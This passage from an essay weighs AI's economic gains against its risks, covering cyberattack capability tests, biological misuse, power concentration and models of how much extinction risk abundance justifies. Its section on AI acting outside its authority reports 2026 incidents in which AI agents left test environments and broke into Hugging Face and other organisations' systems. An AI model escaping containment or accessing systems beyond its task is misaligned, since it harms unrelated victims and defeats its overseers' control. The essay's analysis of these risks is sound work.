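Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra solved the simulation in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that it completed, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never solved it. The median successful run cost $168 with GPT-6.2 Astra and $429 with GPT-6 Astra.

The institute calls these results a floor on what the models can do, but an attacker might achieve less in practice. The institute had switched off the models' safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the models more access at the start than the researchers intended. In Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*, Peter Haigh of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre warns against reading the test as proof that AI can reliably break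 into any well-protected organisation. But he adds that the simulated network may have been more secure than many real ones.

OpenAI first treated a model as "High" in cyber risk in February 2026. Seven months later, in *Path to Astra*, it placed GPT-6 Astra at "Critical", its top level. The 2025 version of its rules defines a "High" model as one that could make existing routes to severe harm easier, and a "Critical" model as one that could open new routes.

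Real cyberattacks have become faster and cheaper, but so far they are not very different in kind. The National Cyber Security Centre reports a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September 2026. According to IBTimes UK, its analysts found that these attacks relied on old weaknesses and that the AI tools gave criminals no new abilities. In India, the time criminals needed to do damage fell from a few days to a few hours. A single AI-run campaign in September hit 395 organisations in 48 countries, according to Eurasia Review's *The AI Agent That Reads Your Data May Belong To Someone Else*, though the attackers did not gain full control of most victims' networks.

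None of these attacks came close to a catastrophe. The Cyber Monitoring Centre estimates that even the 2025 attack on the carmaker Jaguar Land Rover, which stopped production for weeks, cost Britain only about £1.9 billion, or roughly 0.06 percent of its annual GDP. A catastrophe would probably require attackers to disable something like a power grid or a payment system and keep it from recovering. The National Cyber Security Centre thinks that by 2028 criminals will probably have used AI-powered malware to hold some part of Britain's critical infrastructure to ransom.

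Safeguards on the best models give defenders some time before criminals can get similar abilities from open-weight models, which anyone can download and run without the developer's controls. The AI Security Institute found that two recent open-weight models matched the cyber skills of closed models released 4 to 7 months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap was 6 to 10 months. If it stays at 4 to 7 months, criminals could have something like GPT-6 Astra, without safeguards, between January and April 2027. Defenders can use the same abilities first to find weaknesses, but this helps only if somebody fixes them in time. techUK's *NCSC Annual Review* reports that AI found hundreds of possible weaknesses in government code in a British pilot project.

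### Biological misuse

Nuclear weapons have been manageable because very few people control them. Jones asks what would happen if eight billion people each had a red button. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), Amodei argues that few people have had both the skill and the desire to make biological weapons, but that AI could give the skill to those who already have the desire.

This danger also begins at partial cognitive automation, though later than the danger of cyberattacks, because an attacker needs a laboratory and practical skill as well as knowledge. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong and colleagues (2026) tested how much AI helps with that practical work. They randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use either the internet alone or the internet and mid-2025 AI models. Both groups spent eight weeks on tasks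 that together simulated the work of producing a virus.

In the group with AI, 5.2 percent completed the core series, compared with 6.6 percent of the group without it, a difference of about one person. The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks, but none of the differences was statistically significant. Hong and colleagues estimate that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. The trial is good evidence that those models did not turn beginners into competent virologists, but it was too small to rule out a moderate benefit.

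Weak links protect people here, because an attack is a chain of tasks and an attacker who cannot do one of them fails. In the trial, 69 percent of the AI group managed to grow cells, but almost none of the group completed the whole series of tasks. This protection would weaken if AI became much better at coaching people through practical work, and it could largely disappear if anyone could hire a robotic laboratory that didn't check what the work was for.

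The trial provides little evidence about trained scientists or later models. Anthropic wrote in its June 2026 safety report on Claude Mythos 5 that, without safeguards, the model "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", but judged that it had not reached the company's threshold for helping to create new chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic was assessing its own product, but it had no commercial reason to tell customers that the model was more dangerous than it was. Together, the trial and the report suggest that well-funded experts are a greater concern for now than amateurs.

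Damage from a biological attack is also the hardest to repair. A company can copy a software fix to a million computers in a day, whereas the fastest vaccines have taken most of a year to develop. An outbreak that doubled every week would grow about a thousandfold in ten weeks. Such an attack may be much less likely than a large cyberattack, but it could kill far more people, and nobody could undo it.

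### AI that acts outside its authority

In 2026, AI systems repeatedly went beyond their tasks and entered the computers of organisations that had nothing to do with them. iAfrica's *India Says AI Agents From Multiple Providers Accessed Personal and Confidential Data* compares several of these incidents:

| Made public | Whose AI | What happened | Who disclosed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| July | OpenAI | Agents left a test environment and broke into the AI company Hugging Face | Hugging Face disclosed the attack, and OpenAI later its own role |
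| July | Anthropic | Claude models entered three organisations' systems during tests | Anthropic; the victims had not noticed |
| September | OpenAI | Agents accessed four Australian government websites and left files in a health-insurance statistics system | OpenAI, which found no sign that they had reached anyone's medical or criminal records |
| October | Several developers | Agents read confidential business records and personal data at Indian organisations | The developers; none of the victims had noticed |

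These incidents happened during research and testing, so partial cognitive automation is enough for this danger to begin. The harm was small. According to The Indian Express' *IT, finance firms among targets of rogue Anthropic, OpenAI agents*, an Indian official identified the models as OpenAI's and Anthropic's and said the damage in India was relatively limited because the companies had found the problem themselves and warned the government. Eurasia Review rightly warns against confusing such cases with criminals' deliberate attacks, and says there is no evidence that the systems had developed malicious intent.

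The lack of malice is only partly reassuring, because a system that reads a stranger's records to help with its task has still escaped its owner's control. When many copies of a model run at once, they are likely to share the same flaws. METR found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack on Hugging Face. The public learned of most of these cases only because a developer looked for them and chose to report them, so nobody outside the companies can say how many others there were.

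For such behaviour to become catastrophic, AI would probably have to be able to resist correction, or do so much of the work that people could no longer check it. The second condition may be closer. The AI Security Institute (2026) warned the British prime minister that using AI to develop AI could speed up progress considerably in 2027, according to Inc. Russia's summary of a letter the government released on 30 November. Each day, the average OpenAI researcher now oversees AI work that would take a person almost six eight-hour days, up from about half a day at the start of the year. If AI wrote more code and ran more experiments than people could check, companies would have to leave the checking to other AI systems, and errors those systems missed could pass into the next generation of models.

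The institute has no reliable evidence that today's safeguards would control more powerful systems, though this doesn't show that the safeguards will fail. Its leaders call their conclusions a conjecture and admit that much of the data comes from the developers and that a shortage of computing power could slow progress. But the incidents of 2026 show that the companies could not always contain the systems they had, and they would need better containment before much more capable AI arrives.

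The companies increasingly use their best models internally for months before release, so the danger starts earlier. *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (AI Security Institute, 2026) says that risks now emerge during development, and that rapid progress has outpaced several of the practices meant to manage them. Rules that apply only when a product goes on sale would not have prevented any of the incidents in the table.

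### Concentration and gradual loss of power

People could also lose control without any attack or accident. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) argues that economies, states and cultures serve people partly because they need people to function. Companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers. If AI took over those roles one at a time, the pressure to serve people would weaken, even if each replacement looked sensible. A company or country that kept people in charge might fall behind its rivals, so many could feel forced into a change that none of them wanted.

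A general strike illustrates the economic part of the argument. Treat all human work as one task whose share of costs is s, and suppose that half of all workers stop. With σ at 0.5, output falls by the fraction s/(1+s):

- 38 percent if labour's share is 60 percent, as it roughly is now;
- 9 percent if its share is 10 percent;
- 1 percent if its share is 1 percent.

As long as production depends on people, a government or employer cannot easily ignore them. Full cognitive automation would remove much of that protection for office workers, and full automation would remove it for nearly everyone. If machines could also replace police and soldiers, a small group could hold power with very few willing helpers. Amodei counts this among the main dangers, and worries about AI companies as well as governments.

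One objection is that people can have power without doing useful work. Pensioners vote, own property and in many countries benefit substantially from public spending. Kulveit and colleagues would answer that the courts and elections that protect pensioners still depend on working people, and that AI would change those institutions too. It could, for example, shape what people read and believe, or make most of the decisions inside a ministry. This is plausible, but we have no data on how fast institutions would stop serving people who had become economically unnecessary. Laws that gave everyone a share of capital, or kept people in charge of courts and armies, could slow or stop this change.

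Unlike the other three risks, this one would mostly grow alongside abundance instead of coming before it, because the automation that makes people richer also makes them less necessary. Average income could rise the whole time. Concentration of power could start earlier, since even partial cognitive automation can help a government watch its citizens. A company that kept the best models for itself could gain an advantage before anyone outside knew how capable they were.

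### Whether the dangerous period comes first

To illustrate the risks of advanced AI, Amodei imagines a country of 50 million people, all far more capable than any Nobel Prize winner, appearing around 2027. A national security adviser would have to consider what these people wanted, whether criminals or dictators could hire them, how many others they would put out of work, and what else such rapid change might disrupt. Amodei thinks this could be the most serious danger in a century, but that humanity's odds are good if it acts carefully.

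He does not think AI will inevitably turn on people. He proposes training models to have good values, studying what happens inside them, requiring companies to publish their safety tests, and keeping advanced chips from autocracies. He runs a company that is building the technology he warns about, so he has an interest in concluding that careful development can succeed.

Amodei's hopes and fears are about the same level of AI, but the dangers can come first because some kinds of harm take less time. The "country of geniuses" would need years to produce its medical advances, while it could attack a computer network on its first day. This is Jones's asymmetry again, and it holds better for software than for biology, where an attacker also has to do slow physical work.

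The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor disagree. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they compare AI to electricity and the internet, which changed the world over decades. They distinguish between what a model can do and how much power people give it. They argue that hospitals, banks and power companies adopt new technology slowly because mistakes have serious consequences and regulators oversee them, so there would be time to notice problems. Operators could control AI with familiar methods, such as audits, monitoring, limited permissions and automatic shut-offs.

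They also doubt that developers can prevent misuse by making models refuse harmful requests. A request for a persuasive email doesn't show whether the email is meant for a customer or a fraud victim, so they consider email filters a better defence. They would rather make society resilient than restrict AI to a few companies, because restriction would concentrate power and create single points of failure.

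Much of the evidence on cyberattacks supports them. Attackers have mostly used old weaknesses, Britain kept paying benefits while a website was down, and Haigh says the tools and standards needed for protection already exist. But organisations are also slow to adopt those tools, while criminals can try a new model without a regulator's approval. Haigh wants organisations to deal with weaknesses within hours instead of days, but many have ignored the same advice for years.

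The 2026 incidents are harder to fit into Narayanan and Kapoor's account. The agents that read Indian companies' records came from outside during tests, so no hospital or bank had to adopt them first. Slow diffusion protects an organisation only from its own mistakes with AI. The controls that Narayanan and Kapoor recommend could have prevented many of these intrusions, so their advice may be better than their forecast. Those controls would still be a poor substitute for prevention in biology, where a single failure could kill people long before the safeguards improved.

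## How much risk the gains could justify

Safety work can make advanced AI less dangerous but probably not perfectly safe, so a society that wants abundance has to decide how much risk to accept for it. People already accept a greater risk of death for higher pay, as a roofer does when he takes a more dangerous job, though he risks only his own life.

Jones (2023) asks in *The A.I. Dilemma* how long a society should run an AI that makes everyone richer but could kill everyone. In his simple model, each year the AI runs raises consumption per person by 10 percent and carries a 1 percent chance of human extinction. If people survive until they switch it off, they keep the level of consumption they have reached. Jones says he made up the 1 percent for illustration.

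Let g be the growth rate, δ the yearly risk and v the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. Another year of AI is worth the danger as long as

δv < g.

American agencies value a life at around $10 million when they set safety rules. For a 40-year-old with 40 years left, that is $250,000 per year of life, or about six times what the average American consumes in a year. At first, then, the 1 percent risk from another year of AI is equivalent to losing 6 percent of a year's consumption, while the gain is 10 percent. As people get richer, the value of a year of life divided by a year's consumption, v, rises. They should stop when v reaches 10, because the expected loss then equals the gain.

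How soon that happens depends on how quickly people tire of consuming more. Economists measure this with a curvature, γ. When consumption doubles, an extra dollar becomes worth half as much if γ is 1 (called logarithmic utility), a quarter as much if γ is 2, and an eighth as much if γ is 3. The results differ enormously:

| Curvature (γ) | Years of running the AI | Final consumption, as a multiple of today's | Total risk of extinction |
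|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55 | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 1.57 | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.27 | 2% |

If the yearly risk were 2 percent instead of 1, the society should never switch the AI on, whichever of these curvatures is right.

Jones's second model has a single risk of extinction at the start, after which consumption grows by 10 percent a year instead of 2 percent. The highest acceptable risk is about 35 percent when utility is nearly logarithmic, 4.9 percent when its curvature is 2, and 1.9 percent when its curvature is 3. Even if the AI made consumption infinite at once, the last two figures would rise only to 7.1 and 2.6 percent. With exactly logarithmic utility, infinite consumption would justify any risk short of certain extinction. Jones finds this result unappealing, which is one reason to prefer a higher curvature.

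### A simplified example

A simpler calculation, which leaves out time and ordinary growth, shows why the answer changes as people get richer. Set today's consumption c at 1, the value of being dead at 0 and the value of a year of life today at 6. A year of life at consumption c is then worth

6 + ln c with logarithmic utility, or

7 − 1/c with a curvature of 2.

The second formula can never exceed 7, so even unlimited goods would make a year of life only a sixth better than it is now. A rise in consumption from a to b justifies a risk of death of at most 1 − u(a)/u(b), where u is the value of a year:

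| Consumption, as a multiple of today's | Logarithmic utility | Curvature 2 | Curvature 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| From 1 to 3 | 15.5% | 10% | 6.9% |
| From 1 to 10 | 28% | 13% | 7.6% |
| From 3 to 10 | 14.5% | 3.4% | 0.8% |

In the simple task model with σ at 0.5, full cognitive automation would raise consumption to slightly less than three times today's level, and reaching ten times would require robots. With a curvature of 2, the step from three to ten justifies only about a quarter as much risk as the whole rise from one to ten. A society that judged the whole rise at once might accept a 10 percent risk, but if nearly all of that risk came with the step from three to ten, it would do much better to stop at three.

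Jones's own cut-offs are lower because people in his model would also get richer without AI. Infinite consumption would justify a 14 percent risk in the simplified example but only 7.1 percent in his model.

These low figures assume that the value of consumption has a ceiling close to today's level, which is the main reason to doubt them. If people keep inventing new kinds of goods, as Trammell expects, the ceiling may be much higher. Still, the figures fall as people get richer unless utility is close to logarithmic, and rich families mostly buy more of what they already have.

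### Longer lives

Medical gains can justify much more risk than material gains can. Jones supposes that AI also halves the death rate, from 1 percent a year to 0.5 percent, which doubles life expectancy from 100 to 200 years. The acceptable risk then rises from 4.9 to 29 percent with a curvature of 2, and from 1.9 to 26.5 percent with a curvature of 3. Extra years of life don't lose value the way extra goods do. People who want to stay alive also care as much about avoiding death from cancer as death from AI, so they would accept some risk from AI to reduce their risk from disease.

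Even cutting the death rate by a tenth would raise the acceptable risk from 4.9 to 9.7 percent, by Jones's formula with a curvature of 2. But extra years of life justify a risk only if people could not get them more safely. If AI at the level of partial cognitive automation could help find most of the new drugs, those drugs would not justify the risk of building superintelligence. They would even be a reason to wait, because people who expect to live longer have more to lose.

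### What reducing the risk is worth

A society can also pay to make AI safer. *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones 2025) begins with Covid, which had a death rate of about 0.3 percent and led Americans to give up nearly 4 percent of GDP. If a life is valued at $10 million, avoiding a 1 percent risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, which is more than a year's GDP per head. Spread over 20 years, that would justify spending more than 5 percent of GDP a year, provided the money removes the whole risk.

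His model assumes that spending is less effective. In the main case, AI has a 1 percent chance of causing extinction in ten years' time. Spending can remove at most half of that risk, and a full year's GDP would remove a quarter of it. Jones concludes that people who care only about their own lives should spend 15.8 percent of GDP every year for a decade, which would lower the risk to 0.67 percent. Across 10 million simulations with different assumptions, the best level of spending averaged 8.1 percent of GDP. It was at least 1 percent in 65 percent of the simulations and zero in 33 percent, where the risk was small or money did little to reduce it.

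These results look much too high. Spending 15.8 percent of GDP for ten years would cost each American about $134,000, but lowering the risk of death by 0.33 percentage points is worth only about $33,000 if a life is valued at $10 million. The March 2025 draft appears to weigh the benefits of ten years of spending against the cost of one. With all ten years of costs included, the main case justifies spending only if the risk is above about 2.4 percent. In another of Jones's cases, where people also care about one future generation as large as the present one, the justified spending falls from the 29.5 percent of GDP a year he calculates to about 5 percent.

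The value Jones puts on safety does not depend on this model. Lowering the risk by a hundredth of a percentage point would be worth $1,000 to each American, or $340 billion in total. A safety programme that achieved this for a few billion dollars would be worth far more than it cost, but nobody knows which programmes would achieve it. Jones told Gilson (2026), in an interview for Stanford, that he could not say exactly what the right number was.

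### When standing still is dangerous

*The A.I. Dilemma* assumes that a world without advanced AI faces no risk of extinction. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, object to this kind of assumption. If a dangerous technology already exists, a society that stops developing faces the same danger every year. They conclude that the growth rate with the lowest total risk is usually above zero and may be high. Below that rate, faster growth makes people richer and safer.

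Growth can lower the risk by bringing protective technologies sooner and by making people willing to pay more for safety. In the simplified example with a curvature of 2, a year of life is worth 6 years of consumption today, but 69 years of their higher consumption once people are ten times as rich. Risk could therefore rise at first and fall later, as some kinds of pollution have done in countries that grew rich. In Aschenbrenner's original draft, the years in between are a "time of perils", when people can already destroy themselves but are not yet rich enough to spend much on preventing it.

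Suppose the present level of technology carries a 0.5 percent risk of extinction each year. Over 50 years, the total risk is 22 percent. If faster progress brings people to a safe level in 25 years, the total falls to 12 percent. But speed reduces the total only for dangers that last as long as the technology does, such as nuclear war. If the danger comes from each new invention, doubling the speed doubles the yearly risk, and the total is 22 percent again. The danger of losing control of a new AI is mostly of this second kind, and haste could make it worse by leaving less time for testing.

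An earlier version, by Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), limited the claim to "sector-neutral" acceleration, which excludes AI progress that outruns progress in vaccines and computer security. In a 2019 forum discussion of the original draft, *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, the researcher Carl Shulman doubted that greater wealth would make countries safer. He argued that countries build dangerous weapons because they fear being conquered, and that this fear doesn't go away when they get richer. Aschenbrenner's draft also allows for a case in which risk grows so fast with the size of the economy that people cannot avoid an eventual catastrophe.

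Their basic point still matters, because the acceptable risk is higher if superintelligence would remove other dangers. Suppose that staying at three times today's consumption carried a 5 percent risk of extinction, and that superintelligence would remove that risk. With a curvature of 2, the acceptable risk for moving from three to ten times today's consumption would rise from 3.4 to 8.2 percent.

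### Deaths that delay fails to prevent

About 170,000 people die every day, mostly from disease and ageing. The philosopher Nick Bostrom counts these deaths as a harm of delaying superintelligence. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), he compares building it to risky surgery for an illness that would otherwise be fatal, considering only the interests of people now alive.

He assumes that they have 40 years left on average, and that medicine developed by superintelligence would keep everyone's death rate as low as a healthy 20-year-old's, for a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. Launching at once then lengthens the average life as long as the risk x of killing everyone satisfies

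(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

which means any risk below 97 percent. This figure depends on counting a year of life in the distant future as fully as next year. If people discount future years by 3 percent a year, the limit falls to about 44 percent. If medicine adds only 20 years and they do not discount, it falls to 33 percent.

A society could also wait while researchers make AI safer. In Bostrom's basic timing model, it should launch once the risk has fallen to

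(m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + k),

where m₀ is the yearly death rate before superintelligence, m₁ the rate afterwards and k the rate at which safety work reduces the risk. The last column of the table applies the 3 percent discount:

| Yearly reduction in risk | Launch when risk reaches | Wait if risk starts at 20% | Wait if risk starts at 50% | The same, with discounting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 69% | None | None | 29 years |
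| 10% | 19% | 8 months | 9.4 years | 11.3 years |
| 50% | 3.4% | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 3.9 years |

A long wait is unnecessary if safety research progresses quickly, and if it progresses slowly, people die during the wait for little extra safety. Bostrom expects researchers to learn the most once they have the finished system to study. He therefore recommends being "swift to harbor, slow to berth", which means moving quickly until that point and then pausing for some months or a few years before full use.

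Bostrom's model overstates how many people would die during a short delay. To get an average of 40 remaining years, he assumes that 2.5 percent of people die every year, which would be 205 million deaths in a world of 8.2 billion. The actual figure is about 170,000 a day, or 62 million a year (about 0.76 percent), because most people alive are still far from the ages at which death is common. With the actual rate and a 10 percent yearly reduction in risk, the formula's threshold for launching falls from 19 percent risk to about 6 percent. A society that started at 20 percent risk should then wait roughly a decade instead of eight months. The surgery comparison fits an old person much better than a child.

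### Whose risk and whose gain

Bostrom's calculation gives no weight to people not yet born, though extinction would prevent them from ever living. In the comments on *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he says that he does not claim this is the right view overall, and that it may be one part of a fuller view. One commenter objects that, by the same reasoning, earlier generations should have staked everything on slim chances of immortality.

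How much future people affect the acceptable risk depends on what they would gain from haste. If they would reach ten times today's consumption a generation later anyway, they gain nothing from the risk people take now. In the simplified example with a curvature of 2, counting one such generation as large as ours lowers the acceptable risk of going from three to ten times today's consumption from 3.4 to 1.7 percent, and counting ten lowers it to 0.3 percent. Jones also finds that when AI does not lengthen lives, the acceptable risk approaches zero as people discount the future less. If AI permanently lengthened lives, future people would benefit too, and in one of his cases the acceptable risk exceeds 90 percent. That case also assumes an unchanged birth rate, so longer lives make the population grow faster forever. In his alternative with a fixed number of births and no discounting, doubling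 life expectancy justifies a risk of at most 50 percent.

Consent is harder to put into a formula. Nobody could opt out of a failed superintelligence the way a heart patient can refuse an operation. Bostrom replies that analyzing the trade-offs can inform the decision, whoever ought to make it. That is true, but it leaves open who may decide. An average gain in life expectancy would not give a company the right to risk everyone's lives. A vote in a single country would not give it that right either, since people elsewhere would face the same danger.

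The gains would also be uneven. Suppose half the population became ten times as rich and the other half gained nothing. With a curvature of 2, the acceptable risk for the population as a whole would fall from 13 to 7 percent, and it would be zero for the half that gained nothing. Bostrom argues that old, sick and poor people should generally want superintelligence sooner, because they have less to lose and more to gain. Jones's first model gives a similar result for the poor. When AI raises consumption by 10 percent a year and the curvature is 2, someone who consumes half the American average should accept a yearly risk of up to 4 percent, and someone who consumes twice the average only 0.8 percent. But this assumes that everyone's consumption grows at the same rate. A poor family that owned none of the machines and received no transfers would have little reason to accept the risk unless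 the new medicine reached it.

### Unknown probabilities

Nobody can measure the probability that an AI unlike any before it will kill everyone, and small differences in that probability can reverse the answer to whether the gains justify the risk. In Jones's first model with logarithmic utility, running the AI for 40 years is justified if the yearly risk is 1 percent, but running it at all is not if the risk is 2 percent. Mistakes in the calculation can also change the answer. *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’* (Houlden, 2024) extended Jones's model to include pauses. A year later, Houlden found an error in his code, and the corrected version showed that pausing was the best choice in some cases where the original had not.

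When an AI's risk is uncertain, information about it is valuable. Suppose people accept any risk below 4.9 percent, and an AI's risk is equally likely to be 1 percent or 10 percent. The average is 5.5 percent, so they should not use it. If a reliable test could show which figure was right, they could go ahead in the half of cases where the risk was 1 percent. Bostrom's model with safety tests also supports choosing a rule for responding to the results instead of a launch date. Such a rule helps only if the people in charge are willing and able to delay after a bad result.

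## Post-scarcity visions and the case for stopping short of superintelligence

If most of AI's benefits came before superintelligence and most of the danger came with it, a society would do best to stop before reaching superintelligence. Whether it would give up little by stopping depends on which benefits people want. Some visions of post-scarcity include cheap goods and free time, while others also include new bodies and interstellar travel.

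### What the visions promise

Bostrom (2024), in *Deep Utopia*, supposes that people develop superintelligence safely, govern it well and make good use of it, and asks what they would then do with their lives. He distinguishes five kinds of utopia:

- In a governance and culture utopia, people have better laws and customs.
- In a post-scarcity utopia, they also have plenty of material goods.
- In a post-work utopia, machines do nearly all the work.
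- In a post-instrumental utopia, people no longer need to do anything as a means to something else.
- In a plastic utopia, they can also reshape themselves and their surroundings almost at will.

Most earlier utopian writing was about better government, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review*. People in those books still fell ill and went short of things, but they shared what they had fairly. Post-scarcity in the usual sense combines Bostrom's post-scarcity and post-work utopias. Smith, a blogger for *The Times of Israel*, uses Bill Gates to illustrate the next step, a post-instrumental utopia. Gates does not have to work, but he still has to brush his teeth and go to the gym. In a post-instrumental utopia, his teeth would be clean before he noticed they were dirty, and a pill would keep him fit. AI might even be better than people at raising children, according to The Economist's *If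 AI advances mean machines can do the work*.

The heads of AI companies describe similar futures but say less about how people would spend their days. In February 2026, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind predicted a golden age of discovery in 10 to 15 years, according to Salkunrakentaja's *DeepMindin johtaja ennustaa* (2026). He expects AI to help cure serious diseases and to find materials that make fusion or solar power plentiful, and thinks people may eventually travel to the stars. Faster, Please! reports that he calls this "radical abundance" and compares it to Iain M. Banks's Culture novels. People in those novels have no money and no compulsory work, live for about 400 years and can change sex at will. But AIs called Minds, which are far more intelligent than any person, run their ships and artificial worlds. The novels therefore show superintelligence turning out well, and are a poor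 guide to what people could have without it.

In *Moore's Law for Everything* (2021), Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, imagined the prices of housing, food and education halving every two years. He proposed a 2.5 percent annual tax on the value of large companies and private land, which he thought could pay every American adult about $13,500 a year within a decade. In *The Gentle Singularity* (2025), he expected intelligence and energy to become "wildly abundant" in the 2030s. Basu, in *Why artificial general intelligence poses structural risks to society*, quotes Altman as hoping that AGI will help humanity "maximally flourish in the universe" and as saying this would require "successfully navigating massive risks".

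Cave (2026) offers a more cautious vision in *Principles for a New Utopianism*, published by the DeepMind Institute, an essay platform that Google launched in September 2026. He argues that avoiding disaster is not enough and that people have to decide which changes they want from AGI. Drawing on the turmoil of the twentieth century, he proposes a pragmatic utopianism "of humility and hope". His caution is well founded, since several governments of that century killed millions of people in pursuit of a perfect society.

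### The lowest level that could keep each promise

The visions bundle together promises that require very different levels of AI:

| Promise | Lowest level that could deliver it | What models or evidence support | What is conjecture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap necessities | Partial cognitive automation in rich countries, full automation worldwide | Robots could raise physical output about tenfold | That countries would share the output |
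| No compulsory work | Full automation | A fifth of a tenfold output could pay everyone a high income | That governments would collect and pay it |
| Cures for most disease | Full cognitive automation | AI already designs drugs that reach human trials | That most cures would come within a decade or two |
| Much longer life | Perhaps full cognitive automation, given many decades | Some drugs lengthen the lives of mice | That anything can greatly slow human ageing |
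| Redesigned bodies and minds | Probably superintelligence | Gene therapies and hearing implants make modest changes | Nearly everything beyond that |
| Settlement of space | Full automation | Robots could multiply without human workers | That people could live well there, or reach other stars |

If Wenger is right, rich countries could meet the basic needs of nearly all their people with the buildings and machines they already have. Meeting those needs in the rest of the world would take more than redistribution, because the world produces only about $14,000 per person a year. In the simple task model with σ at 0.5, full cognitive automation would raise that to about $39,000 at the upper end. This would be enough for everyone's necessities if countries shared it equally, but they would not. Software also cannot lay water pipes in a poor city, though robots could.

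Working hours could fall a great deal before work disappeared. In the same model, if everyone displaced from mental work moved to the remaining jobs, each hour of work would produce 2.8 times as much. People could then produce today's output in about 14 hours a week instead of 40, slightly less than Keynes's 15-hour week. They would probably take much of the gain as higher income instead, as they have in the past. Ending compulsory work would require full automation, because otherwise somebody would still have to do nursing and plumbing, and people without savings would still need wages.

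Hassabis believes simulation could make drug development up to a thousand times more efficient. Salkunrakentaja reports that his company Isomorphic Labs, which Google set up in 2021, planned to begin human trials of AI-designed cancer drugs in 2025 but then moved the date to the end of 2026. One delay is weak evidence, but faster design does not by itself shorten the trials. Cowen says even biologists who expect a lot from AI do not believe it will cure everything in a few years. He expects regulators to keep requiring tests on people even when they trust the simulations. Full cognitive automation would probably be enough to find most cures eventually, since the remaining work is the kind that laboratory staff, doctors and patients already do.

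Nobody knows what level of AI it would take to make human lives much longer, because it is unclear how far medicine can slow ageing. The drug rapamycin lengthens the lives of mice by roughly 10 to 25 percent, but no treatment has reliably done the same for people. According to Faster, Please!, Genewein and colleagues think even superintelligence might fail to cure ageing, copy minds into computers or surround a star with solar collectors. Redesigning a mind would also require an understanding of the brain that scientists do not have, and tests on volunteers who might not be the same people afterwards. If these goals can be reached at all, superintelligence seems the most likely way to reach them.

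Space travel depends more on energy than on intelligence. At the speed of the Voyager 1 probe, a ship would take about 75,000 years to cover the distance to the nearest star. At a tenth of the speed of light it would take about 42 years, but accelerating a 1,000-tonne ship to that speed would require at least four fifths of the world's current annual energy use, and stopping it would require more. An economy of self-multiplying robots could eventually supply that energy without superhuman insight. Settling the solar system would be far easier, though people might still prefer to live on Earth.

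### Proposals to stop or slow down

Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who heads the Future of Life Institute, wants people to take the benefits of AI without building the most dangerous systems. In *Keep The Future Human*, Aguirre (2025) rejects the idea that AGI and superintelligence are inevitable. He would close the "gates" to AI that is at once smarter than people, autonomous and able to turn to almost any task. In the chapter *Engineering the future*, he argues that this would still leave room for many other kinds of AI, including systems with any one of these properties. AlphaFold, for example, is superhuman at its one task but can't decide to do something else. To enforce this, he would limit the computing power that companies may use. In the Future of Life Institute's *Why We Should Build AI Tools, Not AI Replacements*, he also calls for strict liability for harm, limits on access and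 international cooperation.

His line falls before full cognitive automation, since an AI that could do everything a person does at a computer would have all three properties, or nearly so. The line is also harder to draw than it was. The best models of late 2026 have already partly crossed it through their skill in mathematics and programming.

Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his work on nanotechnology, would limit AI's independence rather than its ability. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), he describes AI as a collection of services that each do a bounded job and then stop. One service might propose a drug, another plan its tests and a third look for mistakes in the plan, while people choose the goals. Services could also develop better services. Together they might do everything people want from a superintelligence, without any single system having long-term aims of its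 own.

However, customers like AI systems that act independently. The writer Gwern Branwen argued in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016) that a system able to choose its own next step will usually beat one that has to wait for instructions. The spread of coding agents since then supports his argument. A few lines of code turn a programming service into an agent by letting it run its own tests, read the results and try again.

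Vitalik Buterin, a founder of the Ethereum cryptocurrency, argued in *My Techno-Optimism* (2023) for "defensive acceleration", which means speeding up technologies that help people protect themselves, such as cleaner indoor air, faster vaccines and more secure software. These would strengthen the weak points an attacker might target, but would help much less against a superintelligence that looked for weak points nobody had thought of. In *d/acc: One Year Later* (2025), Buterin also proposed emergency controls on AI hardware that could cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99 percent for a year or two.

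Most calls for restraint in 2026 were for delay. Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* compares political institutions to Treebeard, the Tolkien character who takes a day to say hello. On 12 September, Amodei called on the industry to slow down. He proposed placing outside evaluators inside the companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry and cooperating internationally, according to *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion* (ANI, 2026). Of these, Anthropic committed only to admitting the evaluators. Shane Legg, Google DeepMind's chief AGI scientist, thought it "worth considering" to slow releases of the best models without pausing them, according to *Google DeepMind launches the DeepMind Institute* (Constantin, 2026).

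Hassabis wants an American-led body to test the most advanced models, according to Cadena 3's *Google DeepMind inaugura un instituto para ampliar el debate*. Companies would at first submit models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release, and passing could later become compulsory. The body would keep its tests secret so that companies could not train for them. A serious enough situation could lead to a coordinated slowdown. A review just before release would come too late to prevent intrusions like those of 2026, so Amodei's resident evaluators look more useful against them. The futurist David Wood argues on dw2blog for a global pause on developing new frontier models, which he considers the only reliable route to a flourishing future.

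Slowing down could give safety researchers another five years if they need them. Stopping addresses a different worry, that nobody can ever make superintelligence safe, in which case arriving five years later would only postpone the disaster.

### How much of the benefit needs superintelligence

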